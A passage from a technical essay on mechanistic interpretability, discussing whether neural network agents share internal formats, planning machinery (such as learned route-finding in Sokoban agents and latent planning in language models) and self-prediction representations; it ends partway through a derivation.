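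He does expect the world-model to have a consistent internal format. His original reason was that pooling knowledge improves prediction. The later essay adds that the world-model is itself an interface between the environment and everything in the agent that makes decisions. *Value Formation* applies the same reasoning to a newly developed search mechanism. Training can connect this mechanism to the world-model and the common channel with few changes, because both already have coherent formats. Making each heuristic readable, however, would take many training steps.

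If this is right, interfaces are efficient to study, because decoding one format gives access to everything the network expresses in it. Editing a message should also have fewer side effects than editing weights, because the message exists only to pass information on. The pooling argument is still the weakest part of the case, because it supports only a useful connection between two circuits, not a common format.

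### An analogy from electronics

John Wentworth's argument for consistent interfaces doesn't need one part to come first. His example is a signal buffer, an electronic component that passes on a logical 0 or 1 and cleans up the voltage that carries it. It might read any input below 2 volts as a 0 but always output a 0 at less than half a volt, so noise doesn't build up along a chain of components.

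Suppose a training process adjusts two such components in series until the pair passes on 0s and 1s correctly. Let $A_i(b)$ be the range of voltages that count as the value $b$ at interface $i$. Component $i$, with adjustable settings $\theta_i$, respects the interfaces on either side of it if

$$f_i(x, \theta_i) \in A_{i+1}(b) \quad \text{for every } x \in A_i(b) \text{ and } b \in \{0, 1\}$$

Once the ranges are fixed, each component can use any settings that meet its own condition, whatever the other one does, so the number of ways to build the whole system is the product of the numbers for the two parts. A very wide range in the middle makes the first component's job easy and the second's hard, leaving perhaps 1,000 workable settings for the first and 10 for the second, or 10,000 combinations. A moderate range might leave 200 for each, or 40,000 combinations. Wentworth conjectures that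 training tends to produce interfaces that nearly the largest possible number of settings can satisfy.

One commenter doubted that real tasks leave this much freedom, since a network can nearly always use spare capacity to lower its loss a little. He suggested looking for freedom one input at a time. For instance, the weights that store the location of the Eiffel Tower can vary without affecting the output on most inputs, because few inputs have anything to do with it.

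Even if the guess is right, it predicts only that the interface will have some consistent code. Two components that use a high middle voltage for 0 and a low one for 1 might have just as many workable settings as two that use the reverse. The analogy also gives no reason to expect different components to work alike inside, because a component can use any settings compatible with its interfaces.

### The same format with different insides

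Ruthenis and his critic disagreed about that last point in 2022. The critic expected a somewhat consistent format on the grounds that every heuristic is a function from part of the world-model to part of the action space, $h: M_s \to A_s$. Ruthenis agreed that inputs and outputs would have a consistent format, which he compared to the published interface of a program, but said this wasn't what he had meant. In his view, an observer still couldn't predict what a heuristic would do without watching it act, and no heuristic would have a standard part that revealed its aim.

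A thought experiment helps separate the two claims. Suppose the house has six rooms, and a mouse-chasing heuristic takes as input the agent's room, the mouse's room and whether the pantry door is open, which gives 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 possible inputs. One version is a lookup table with 72 entries, each giving a direction to move in. Another contains a map of the house and searches it for the shortest route to the mouse. Both return the same direction, in the same code, for every input, so nobody could tell them apart by examining their messages.

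The planner and the table respond very differently when an experimenter alters their internals. Changing the planner's target from the mouse's room to the cat's room makes it chase the cat. The table has no target to replace, so the experimenter would have to work out and rewrite its entries. If a builder adds a door between two rooms, one change to the planner's map corrects all its routes, while the table may need many corrections. So Ruthenis is right that a common format does not determine how a heuristic works or what it aims at.

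The thought experiment is easiest to believe with only 72 inputs, though. If any pair of the six rooms might have an open doorway between them, there are $2^{15}$, or 32,768, possible floor plans. A heuristic that uses the floor plan as well as the two positions would need a table with 1,179,648 entries. A small network couldn't store that many independent entries, so if it chose well in nearly all of those situations, it would have to exploit some regularity in them. We can therefore learn something about the mechanism from the format and the range of competent behaviour, but we can't identify the aim, because searching for the mouse and searching for reward produce the same routes as long as the two are always in the same place.

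The critic's argument also has a gap, because the expression $M_s \to A_s$ specifies which quantities are a heuristic's inputs and outputs but not how the network encodes them. Two heuristics that both take in a distance and output a direction could still use unrelated activation patterns to encode those quantities. The argument supports a common encoding only if it also assumes a common receiver, such as the mechanism that settles conflicts.

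### What makes a world-model explicit

For Ruthenis, as noted earlier, an explicit world-model differs from a set of linked detectors in that a planner can use its contents flexibly.

His main example is a person resting in an unfamiliar forest at night who hears crunching nearby and is suddenly on guard. The reaction depends on knowledge about predators, but the person can use that knowledge only through the reaction, and may not know why the sound is alarming. After thinking it over, the person can state a rule about such sounds and use it to choose a campsite away from a noisy waterfall, teach a child, or work out by analogy what to watch for in an environment with no sounds. The reaction alone can't be used in these ways, because it occurs only when the person hears or vividly imagines the crunching.

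Ruthenis then noticed that he counted knowledge as part of the world-model only if it was consciously accessible and consistently formatted. He conceded that this made his definition rather circular, and accepted the consequence. This weakens his claim more than he suggests, because if only consistently formatted knowledge counts, the claim that the world-model has a consistent format is true by definition. It also doesn't establish how much of an agent's knowledge the world-model contains. An agent's world-model could contain a single fact, while the rest of its knowledge is embedded in its reactions.

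A causal intervention can test whether a fact is available for general use or only to one circuit, without reference to consciousness or format. An experimenter changes the agent's representation of the fact and checks which behaviours change to match. For example, the experimenter might change "the pantry door is open" to "the pantry door is closed". If the chase, the escape and the choice of a hiding place all change appropriately, the fact is available for general use. If only the chase changes, only the chasing circuit can use the fact, however many other detectors are connected to it. By this test, a representation is more explicit the more uses it serves.

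### One edit, many uses

No one seems to have run this test on an agent like the one in the house, but Anthropic's researchers have done something close to it with language models. A transformer's residual stream, the channel through which the subgoal controllers worked, is a natural place to look for common formats. Sharing this channel doesn't guarantee a common format, because two layers could communicate along a direction that no other layer uses.

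Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions with many uses, mainly in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took the idea from a theory in neuroscience in which specialised brain processes work separately until some information enters a hub, the global workspace, that makes it available to all of them. Their method starts by measuring how a small change to the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, affects the final layer at that position and every later one:

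$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The average covers many positions in a thousand prompts, to separate what a direction generally does from what it does in one text. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding more of the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the word "spider" now or later. The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of derivatives like $J_\ell$.

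To test whether the model uses these directions, they exchange one concept for another. If the columns of $V$ are the directions for "spider" and "ant", then

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ lists how much of each direction the residual stream contains, and $\sigma$ swaps the two numbers. If $c$ was (3, 0), it becomes (0, 3), and the rest of the stream stays as it was. Given the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers 8. After the swap it answers 6, although neither animal's name appears in the prompt or the answer.

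On 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step like this, swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it works out the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8".

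The experiment closest to the test for an explicit world-model used the same swap for several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present along its direction before the swap. So the model uses a shared format for some kinds of information, while for others it uses either a different code or one that this method doesn't capture.

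In another example, the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the readout of the middle layers. Replacing these with "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". This is a single prompt, but the result fits earlier work by Wendler and colleagues, who decoded English-like intermediate steps from models processing other languages. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense thinks in English. A more cautious reading is that both languages use one direction for size. If most of the prompts behind the average were in English, the lens would give that direction an English label even if it belonged to no particular language.

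One experiment comes closer to testing for sub-policies. The model read a record of choices between two options, the latest being A, and then read that the outcome had made it happy or sad. Words such as "repeat" appeared in the readout after a happy outcome, and words such as "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the directions for the two sets of words reversed the model's choice in both cases. Because the prompt had named both strategies, the experiment shows that the model represents a choice between strategies in this format, but not that it has a learned sub-policy for each.

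### What stays outside the common format

These directions account for only a small part of what is in the residual stream. The researchers recorded the model's activations when they asked it to talk about a concept, and split each recording into a part made from at most 16 of the lens directions and a remainder. The first part contained 6–7% of the variation. When they told the model to think of an item in some category and swapped the first part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder instead had this effect in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers held the lens directions at their original values. A probe trained on the whole stream could easily detect the concept from the remainder, even though the remainder has almost no influence on what the model reports.

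A network can also encode the same fact in a separate form that serves only one purpose. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, so it must still have encoded the language in a form that the swap didn't affect. Across eight passages, the model almost always named the swapped-in language and answered questions that depended on the language accordingly, but its continuations hardly changed.

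The separation was even clearer for line lengths. To continue a passage with lines of about 46 characters, the model must track the count, but no numbers appeared in the readout while it did so, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for a line's length, numbers appeared at many positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

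This resembles Ruthenis's division between knowledge available to a planner and knowledge that only a particular reaction can use, although here one network has both kinds of access to the same fact. It also limits his argument for consistent formats, because training left some circuits with their own formats even though a shared one was available. Presumably those circuits didn't need to exchange information with the rest of the network.

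Where the common format exists, the model's weights seem to favour it. In the middle layers, the next layer's nonlinear part amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. The researchers also identified attention heads, the components that copy information between positions in the text, that preferentially relayed these directions. They planted a concept in the model's activations and told the model that someone might have implanted a thought there. The model normally reported the concept in 54% of trials, but in only 9% without the top 1% of relaying heads. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads didn't lower the rate. In ordinary text, removing the relaying heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions, so much of its processing doesn't depend on them.

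The method is biased because it finds directions by their effect on words, and it can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, shows up as two separate words. The readout is also an unordered list, so an observer who saw "cat", "mouse" and "sofa" couldn't tell which animal was behind the sofa. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers. The lens shows little in roughly the first third of the layers, which may be due to the model itself or to a failure of the lens. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will depend on the common format.

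The researchers work for the company that makes the models, but they got outside scrutiny before publication. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the findings were still changing during their exchanges with a member of the team, partly in response to their questions.

It is less clear how far the results extend to other agents. All of a language model's output passes through one matrix that scores tens of thousands of tokens, so its layers share a receiver with tokens for nearly every everyday concept. The house agent's last layer only has to choose among a few movements, so the agent would probably be under less pressure to encode cats, doors and distances in one general format, unless another part of the agent, such as a planner, needed them all.

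### From one agent to another

Even if every agent developed common formats, the formats could differ between agents. Nayebi's Corollary 5, which matches two agents' memories, allows the translation between them to be an arbitrary lookup table. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) tried to find such a translation for three agents that play Go on a 7×7 board. The agents had the same network design but started from different random weights. Two learned from reward, one of them with much less training, and the third learned by imitating the Go program GnuGo.

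Pravetz sorted each agent's activations into 64 clusters and trained a small policy that received only the number of the current cluster. He then paired one agent's clusters with another's to maximize the total similarity of their centres. This pairing let him run the first agent's policy on the second agent's network without further training. The imitator's policy won 76.4% of its games against GnuGo when it ran on the less-trained agent's network, while the less-trained agent's policy won 38.7% on the imitator's network. The similarity score doesn't depend on direction, so it was 0.045 in both cases. Across all pairs of agents, it had almost no relation to the win rate. Pravetz concludes that the win rate depends on how good the original policy is.

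The win rates don't reliably show whether any strategy carried over. One faulty pairing made the policy play the same action regardless of the board, and it won 97.2% of its games. The imitator's network put every position it received into a single cluster, so a policy running on it couldn't respond to the board either, which makes the 38.7% hard to interpret. Without any pairing by similarity, the win rate was only 9.2%, but this amounts to one more random pairing because cluster numbers are arbitrary. The random pairings Pravetz tried won anywhere from 0% to 96% of their games. The method also failed completely on the video game Breakout, where the clusters didn't capture the ball's motion.

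*Prism* is therefore weak evidence about what makes transfer work, but its similarity scores illustrate a difficulty in comparing agents. The scores were all close to zero, even though the networks had the same design and had learned the same game. Agents that drew exactly the same distinctions could still score this low, because training from different random weights does not make a particular unit represent the same thing in each network. Similarity between raw activations is thus a poor test of whether two agents' messages correspond. Someone who had decoded one house agent's channel would need a translation to read a second agent's. They would have to check that translation by intervening, for instance by writing the translated message for "the pantry door is closed" into the second agent and seeing whether it takes another route.

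## Whether sub-policies reuse the same planning machinery

Parts of a network can exchange messages in one format and still do all their calculations separately. When the house agent chases a mouse, runs from a cat, looks for food, hides or explores, it has to know whether it can reach the far side of a room. The critic in the 2022 exchange doubted that training would produce five heuristics that each work this out slightly differently, and thought they might share the machinery instead. The critic also thought such sharing might be part of how a general-purpose search forms.

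Ruthenis agreed that some reuse was likely, but he expected training to hard-wire it. Training might connect the hiding heuristic to the cat heuristic so that they always fire together, or make one heuristic always inhibit another. He thought heuristics couldn't make such arrangements themselves while the agent runs. For example, the hiding heuristic couldn't detect that the mouse heuristic is computing the same route and reuse the result on that occasion only, and the two couldn't examine each other's aims and negotiate.

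Fixed wiring allows more flexibility than "always" suggests, though. Suppose the agent has one route-finder, whose destination is

$$d = g\,x_{\text{cupboard}} + (1-g)\,x_{\text{mouse}}$$

where the $x$ terms are positions and $g$ is the activation of a unit that is 1 when a cat is in view and 0 otherwise. No weight changes while the agent runs, but the hiding heuristic has the use of the route-finder when there is a cat, and the mouse heuristic has it the rest of the time. Ruthenis is still right that this involves no bargaining. Training had to supply the switch, and if the agent meets a dog for the first time, $g$ may stay at 0 and the route-finder will go on leading it to the mouse.

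### Three grades of reuse

An agent could find out which squares of a floor it can reach by spreading a mark outwards from its own position. Let $r_k(x)$ be 1 if square $x$ has a mark after $k$ rounds, and 0 otherwise. Each round applies the rule

$$r_{k+1}(x) = \mathrm{open}(x) \cdot \max_{y \in N(x)} r_k(y)$$

where $N(x)$ contains $x$ and the squares next to it, and $\mathrm{open}(x)$ is 0 for walls and closed doors. In a corridor of five open squares with the agent at one end, the mark arrives at the other end after four rounds. If the third square is a closed door, the mark never gets past the second.

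Two heuristics share components if removing the same units damages both behaviours. This is the weakest form of reuse, because the units may do a different job for each heuristic, as in the earlier example of the chase and escape codes for a door.

Two sub-policies share an operation if the same units do the same calculation for both, such as spreading marks across the floor. To show this, a researcher has to work out the calculation in one and use it to predict what an intervention will do in the other. Two copies of a calculation in separate weights, like the two adders that Csordás and colleagues found, don't count as reuse.

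Sub-policies share a planner if one mechanism takes different goals as inputs and works out how to pursue each. Ruthenis's general-purpose search is such a planner. His example is a heuristic for finding places where a predator could lie in ambush. At first the heuristic relies on its own crude analysis, but once the agent has a general-purpose search, the heuristic can pass the problem to the search, along with some starting points. The test for a shared planner is whether the agent produces a sensible plan for a new goal when only the goal is changed.

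### A learned planner in Sokoban

The best evidence about planning machinery in agents trained by reward comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in these studies use a 2019 design with three recurrent layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation for every square of the board. The network has no built-in model of the game's rules and no built-in search procedure, so it had to learn any planning from reward.

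Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". A probe given only one layer's 32 activations at that square did far better than a probe given the raw contents of the board, so the network had already computed much of the answer. Adding the activations at the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

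Across a whole board, the probes' predictions mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over the network's 15 extra runs. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from this extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

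To test whether the plans drive behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They then changed the activations $g_{x,y}$ at particular squares:

$$g_{x,y} \leftarrow g_{x,y} + w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the probe's list of weights for answer $k$. They added the pattern for "never" along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they added patterns from untrained probes, scaled to a similar strength.

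| Route changed | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Trained | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Untrained | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | Trained | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Untrained | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes' success rates for the agent's route varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. The comparison is clearest for the box's route at the last layer, where the untrained probes almost never succeeded.

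Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI agents a trained network and the research question from the original study, which Chung also worked on, but withheld the published results. The agents recovered an average of 75.8% of the findings and did best on those that needed only probes, but they did not discover that the network searches from both ends. This suggests that reading a plan from activations is easier than working out how the network made it.

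### How the network extends a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the mechanism in the weights of a similar network trained on 10×10 boards. They inspected all 96 of its channels and found that 59 hold parts of routes. For example, one of these path channels might be active wherever the agent will push a box to the right.

The researchers checked this by erasing what the channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the rate at which the agent solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the rate by 41.3%. When the researchers changed the path channels to indicate a different next move, the agent made that move in 88.1% of cases. Editing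 the box or agent channels directly worked better than using probes. For the agent's own movements, direct editing succeeded in 53.2% of cases and probes in 20.7%. The probes had also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

The network builds routes in a way that resembles the spreading of marks, except that it starts from both ends. Leaving out the gates that control its memory, the activation $p$ of a "push right" channel along one row changes roughly like this:

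$$p_{k+1}(x) = \phi\big(p_k(x) + a\,p_k(x-1) + b\,p_k(x+1) + s(x)\big)$$

Here $s(x)$ is a signal from the board, positive at a box or next to a target and negative at an obstacle, and $\phi$ keeps the result between −1 and 1. The term with $a$ extends a route forwards from a box, and the term with $b$ extends it backwards from a target. Taufeeque and colleagues use the name "plan-extension kernels" for the tables of weights that extend routes in this way.

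In an empty row with a box in column 2 and a target in column 6, the agent has to push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. Activation starts at column 2, where the box is, and at column 5, beside the target. After one round it has spread to columns 3 and 4, which completes the route. If activation started only at the box, completing the route would take three rounds.

Other kernels extend routes around corners by passing activation between channels for different directions, but their weights are smaller, so routes tend to continue straight. If a route runs into an obstacle, the negative activation there travels back along the route through the $b$ term and deletes the last few steps, so another route can replace it. When two routes for the same box work, the channels for their first moves suppress each other at the box's square until only the stronger is active. In a level with two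 equally good routes, removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

These findings are strong evidence for a shared operation. The same kernels extend the routes of different boxes to different targets, and the researchers understood them well enough to predict the effects of changing them. For instance, multiplying the plan-extension kernels by 1.4 stabilised longer routes, and the network then solved a 40×40 level, which has 16 times as many squares as its training boards. The researchers found similar kernels in four other networks that started from different random weights.

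### What the design imposes

Much of this sharing, however, comes from the network's design. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same small table of weights at every square. A 3×3 table connecting one channel to another has 9 weights, whereas a separate weight for every pair of squares on a 10×10 board would require 10,000. Because all squares share the same weights, the network couldn't have learned one way of extending routes in the top-left corner and another in the bottom-right. It also had to use the same weights each time it ran its layers. The critic predicted that training would avoid duplicating calculations, but here the design had already ruled out most of the duplication.

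Training produced some reuse that the design didn't require. Routes growing from boxes and routes growing from targets use the same path channels, which lets them meet, and the kernels that extend a good route also help delete a bad one. But the agent's walking route and the boxes' routes mostly use separate channels, ten for the agent and twenty for the boxes. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, but that network is convolutional too, so the difficulty remains.

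The case for a shared planner depends on what counts as a different goal. The network that Bush and colleagues studied takes the positions of boxes and targets as inputs, and it formed plans even for boards with more boxes and targets than it had seen in training. But its goal was always to get boxes onto targets. The house agent would have to use one route-finder both to reach a mouse and to get away from a cat, and Sokoban doesn't require anything like that. The interventions also changed the agent's route but not its goal. The networks that Kobayashi and colleagues steered with subgoal codes did pursue different goals in new orders, but nobody has shown that they used a single route-finder for all the colours.

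### Planning ahead in language models

Language models perform a much wider range of tasks, so they are a better place to look for a single planner with many uses. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning that a model does without writing the plan down. They define a model as planning if, given a text of $n$ tokens, it has a representation of a future token $t$ that causes it both to produce $t$ at position $n+k$, with $k > 1$, and to write words before $t$ that prepare for it.

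Being able to read a future word from the activations meets neither condition. Even a representation that causes the model to produce that word may fail the second. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and this may be why it produces "Austin" two tokens later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called, so the representation of "Austin" probably had no part in choosing "is".

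One of their tasks uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an accountant", and it can only choose "an" reliably if it has some information about the noun. In another task, four of five dogs leave, and the model has to choose between "there is" and "there are". The researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All five usually got "a" right, but only the largest was reliable with "an", getting more than 80% correct. The two smallest always chose "a", and the middle two fell in between. Models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog", so not knowing the answer doesn't explain the failures.

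Hanna and Ameisen broke the models' activations down into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change made much difference where "a" was correct, perhaps because a model can produce "a" by default. The effects were much weaker when the researchers held all other features constant, so the noun features must work largely through later features that favour one article over the other.

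Rhymes gave a different result. The models completed couplets from 985 first lines, and the largest found a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. The researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for another sound. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so these features meet the first condition. But the rest of the line didn't lead toward the new rhyme. With the boost still on, the models were no more likely to reach it from the altered line than from the line they had originally written. They seem to write most of the line without planning a particular ending, then retrieve the rhyme sound near the end. An earlier study found more planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a "rabbit" feature influenced the words leading up to "rabbit".

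Hanna and Ameisen conclude from this that the models' planning abilities are piecemeal. The successful circuits are similar in that features for the planned word activate features that choose the words before it, but the models don't use one circuit for every planning task. A model may learn to plan for "an" because the case is common and planning for it often lowers the loss, but never learn to plan a couplet. The features for the planned word also don't seem specific to planning. The "accountant" features just represent accountants, so tasks can share them without sharing a planner.

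This is evidence, but not proof, against a shared planner in models of this size. A model with a single planner might also fail at couplets if the right information didn't reach the planner. The training method may matter too. In pretraining, a language model predicts each word of a text that someone else wrote, so if it wrongly predicts "a", the text still continues with "an" and the mistake doesn't affect what follows. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions has to continue from its mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this could put more pressure on a model to plan.

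### Circuits that serve two tasks

Tasks that don't share a planner may still share smaller pieces of machinery. One way to find out is to identify the circuit for each task and count the components they have in common, but the count means little without a baseline. Suppose that each circuit contains $k$ of the network's $N$ components. If the second were a random selection, each component of the first would have a chance of $k/N$ of being in it, so the expected number in common would be

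$$k \cdot \frac{k}{N} = \frac{k^2}{N}$$

Two random sets of 20 components out of 400 share one on average, while two random sets of 200 share 100. Circuits that each take up half the network would therefore share about half their components even if they were unrelated.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) is an early comparison of the circuits that GPT-2 Medium uses for two tasks. In one task, the model reads about Matthew and Robert and has to name Matthew as the person to whom Robert gave a ring. In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them. The circuits contained 29 and 28 of the model's 384 attention heads. They shared 25 heads, which is 78% of the 32 that appeared in at least one circuit. Random sets of the same sizes would share about two.

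The two circuits could easily overlap more than random sets of heads would, because both tasks consist mainly of copying a word from earlier in the text. But circuits for different tasks don't always overlap. In the smaller GPT-2 model, the circuit for the names task shares essentially no heads with a circuit for judging which of two numbers is greater.

The shared heads also seem to do the same work in both tasks. In the names task, some heads detect that "Robert" appears twice. Inhibition heads then steer the later mover heads away from the repeated name, and the mover heads copy the remaining one. In the colours task, many of the same heads detect that the object in the question has appeared before, and mostly the same mover heads copy its colour. The inhibition heads are also active, but they don't help because they respond to all the colours, including the right one, and the model gave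 the right colour only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours, along with another head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. The improvement alone is weak evidence of reuse, because they used the correct answers to decide where the heads should attend, and the extra head would lower the score of a wrong colour in any case. Stronger evidence is that the mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the analysis of the names task. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. These results support a shared operation for choosing among words in the text.

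The colours-task result also fits Ruthenis's view that training hard-wires reuse. The network had machinery that could have solved the task, but no way to use it when needed. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question concerned isn't ready by the time the inhibition heads run. A transformer goes through its layers once per token, so a late layer can't pass its output back to an earlier one in the same pass. If the house agent had a transformer's design and found routes in its early layers, a heuristic that chose a destination only in a late layer couldn't use those early layers to find the route in that pass. Training might then produce a second route-finder deeper in the network, even though the first could do the same job.

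In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) found that the same heads can matter for two tasks, but did not establish what the heads do in each. From the 384 heads in Pythia-410M, also the total in the earlier model, they selected eight for their influence on how the model responds to the number of times a meaningless symbol appears. Removing these eight lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on a task in ordinary English, deciding whether more reports supported one state of affairs than another. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points.

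The heads are thus shared components, but even small changes to the symbol task affected how well a set of heads transferred. The researchers took sets selected for one ordering of the symbols and replaced those heads' outputs when the symbols came in another order. Some sets reproduced most of the effect of changing the count, while others left the model further from that effect than making no replacement.

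### The same sums in digits and in words

If two tasks need the same calculation, a model that reuses its machinery should do better than one that doesn't. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested this with sums written in digits, such as 44 + 22, and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They gave 13 language models 2,000 problems in each format. To estimate how much a unit $i$ mattered, they compared a problem $x$ with a version $x'$ in which every plus became a minus and every minus a plus:

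$$\mathrm{attrib}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the unit's activation, and $M$ measures how strongly the model's output favors its answer to $x$ over its answer to $x'$. The derivative comes from the run on $x'$. The method uses the model's own answers, right or wrong, so it finds the circuit the model uses. The circuit for each format is the 1% of units with the highest scores.

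The researchers measured overlap as the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. By the formula for random sets, the overlap expected by chance is about

$$\frac{k^2/N}{2k - k^2/N} = \frac{0.01}{2 - 0.01} \approx 0.005$$

| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digit circuit | Overlap relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 29 times |
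| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 16 times |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 14 times |

All three overlaps are far above chance, but an overlap of 0.145 means roughly three quarters of the units in each circuit are missing from the other. The models therefore reuse only part of their machinery for digits when the same sums are written in words.

Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian result is not statistically significant with 13 models. Most models also tended to solve the problems that engaged the digit circuit most strongly. When a problem hardly engaged the circuit, the model almost always failed, but strong engagement didn't guarantee success.

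de Varda and colleagues confirmed the link by intervention. While a model read the sign-flipped problem, they gave the digit circuit the activations it had on the original. This restored more of the model's original preference on problems that it answered correctly, in 35 of the 38 combinations of model and format that they tested. For one model, they also compared engagement with other predictors. It did at least as well as trained probes, but a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success about as well in English and clearly better in Spanish and Italian.

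The results show that components are shared and give some reason to suspect that the operation is too, since units doing unrelated work would be unlikely to help with the answer. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which procedure the shared units carry out. Easier problems might also engage the circuit more strongly and be more likely to come out right for some other reason. A stronger test would be to work out how the circuit carries a digit from the ones column to the tens in "48 + 27", then predict which wrong answer the model will give to "forty-eight plus twenty-seven" when that step is disrupted.

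## Representations that predict the agent's own future states and actions

Sub-policies can share a format or a route-finder even if the network contains no information about which of them will act next. The critic in the 2022 exchange thought an agent could learn this information too if it were trained to predict its own future.

"Self-prediction" can mean at least three things. In reinforcement learning, it usually means that an agent's internal state at one moment predicts its internal state at the next. It can also mean that the agent has a model of its own future actions and, for example, predicts that it will stop chasing a mouse when a cat appears. Or it can mean that the agent reports accurately on itself, for instance by signalling to an experimenter that its cat-avoidance is active.

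The house agent could have any of these abilities without the others. Its internal state might predict the result of each movement but contain no information about which movement it will choose. The agent might also predict that it will run from the cat but have no output for reporting this.

### Predicting the next internal state

In the usual method, an encoder $f$ turns the agent's history $h_t$ into an internal state $f(h_t)$. A predictor $g$ takes that state and the agent's action $a_t$ and estimates the next internal state. Training lowers the loss

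$$L = \lVert g(f(h_t), a_t) - f(h_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $f(h_{t+1})$ is the target. Training usually holds the target fixed, which means that gradient descent moves the prediction towards the target but not the target towards the prediction. Agents normally learn this task alongside reward. It gives them something to learn from at every step, even if they rarely catch a mouse, and they don't have to predict every pixel of the next view.

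The loss is flawed because it can be zero even when the representation carries no information about the history. This happens if $f$ returns the same list of numbers $c$ for every history and $g$ also returns $c$. The agent then predicts its next internal state perfectly but can't distinguish a cat from an empty room. Researchers call this collapse, and it can also be partial, as when fifty units carry only five units' worth of information.

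A fixed target doesn't rule out the constant solution, but it does change the path that training takes. Suppose the internal state is a single number $wx$, where $x$ is something the agent observes and $w$ is a weight. Let $x$ have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$ with its next value $x'$. Leaving out the action, let the predictor multiply the state by $p$. The average loss is

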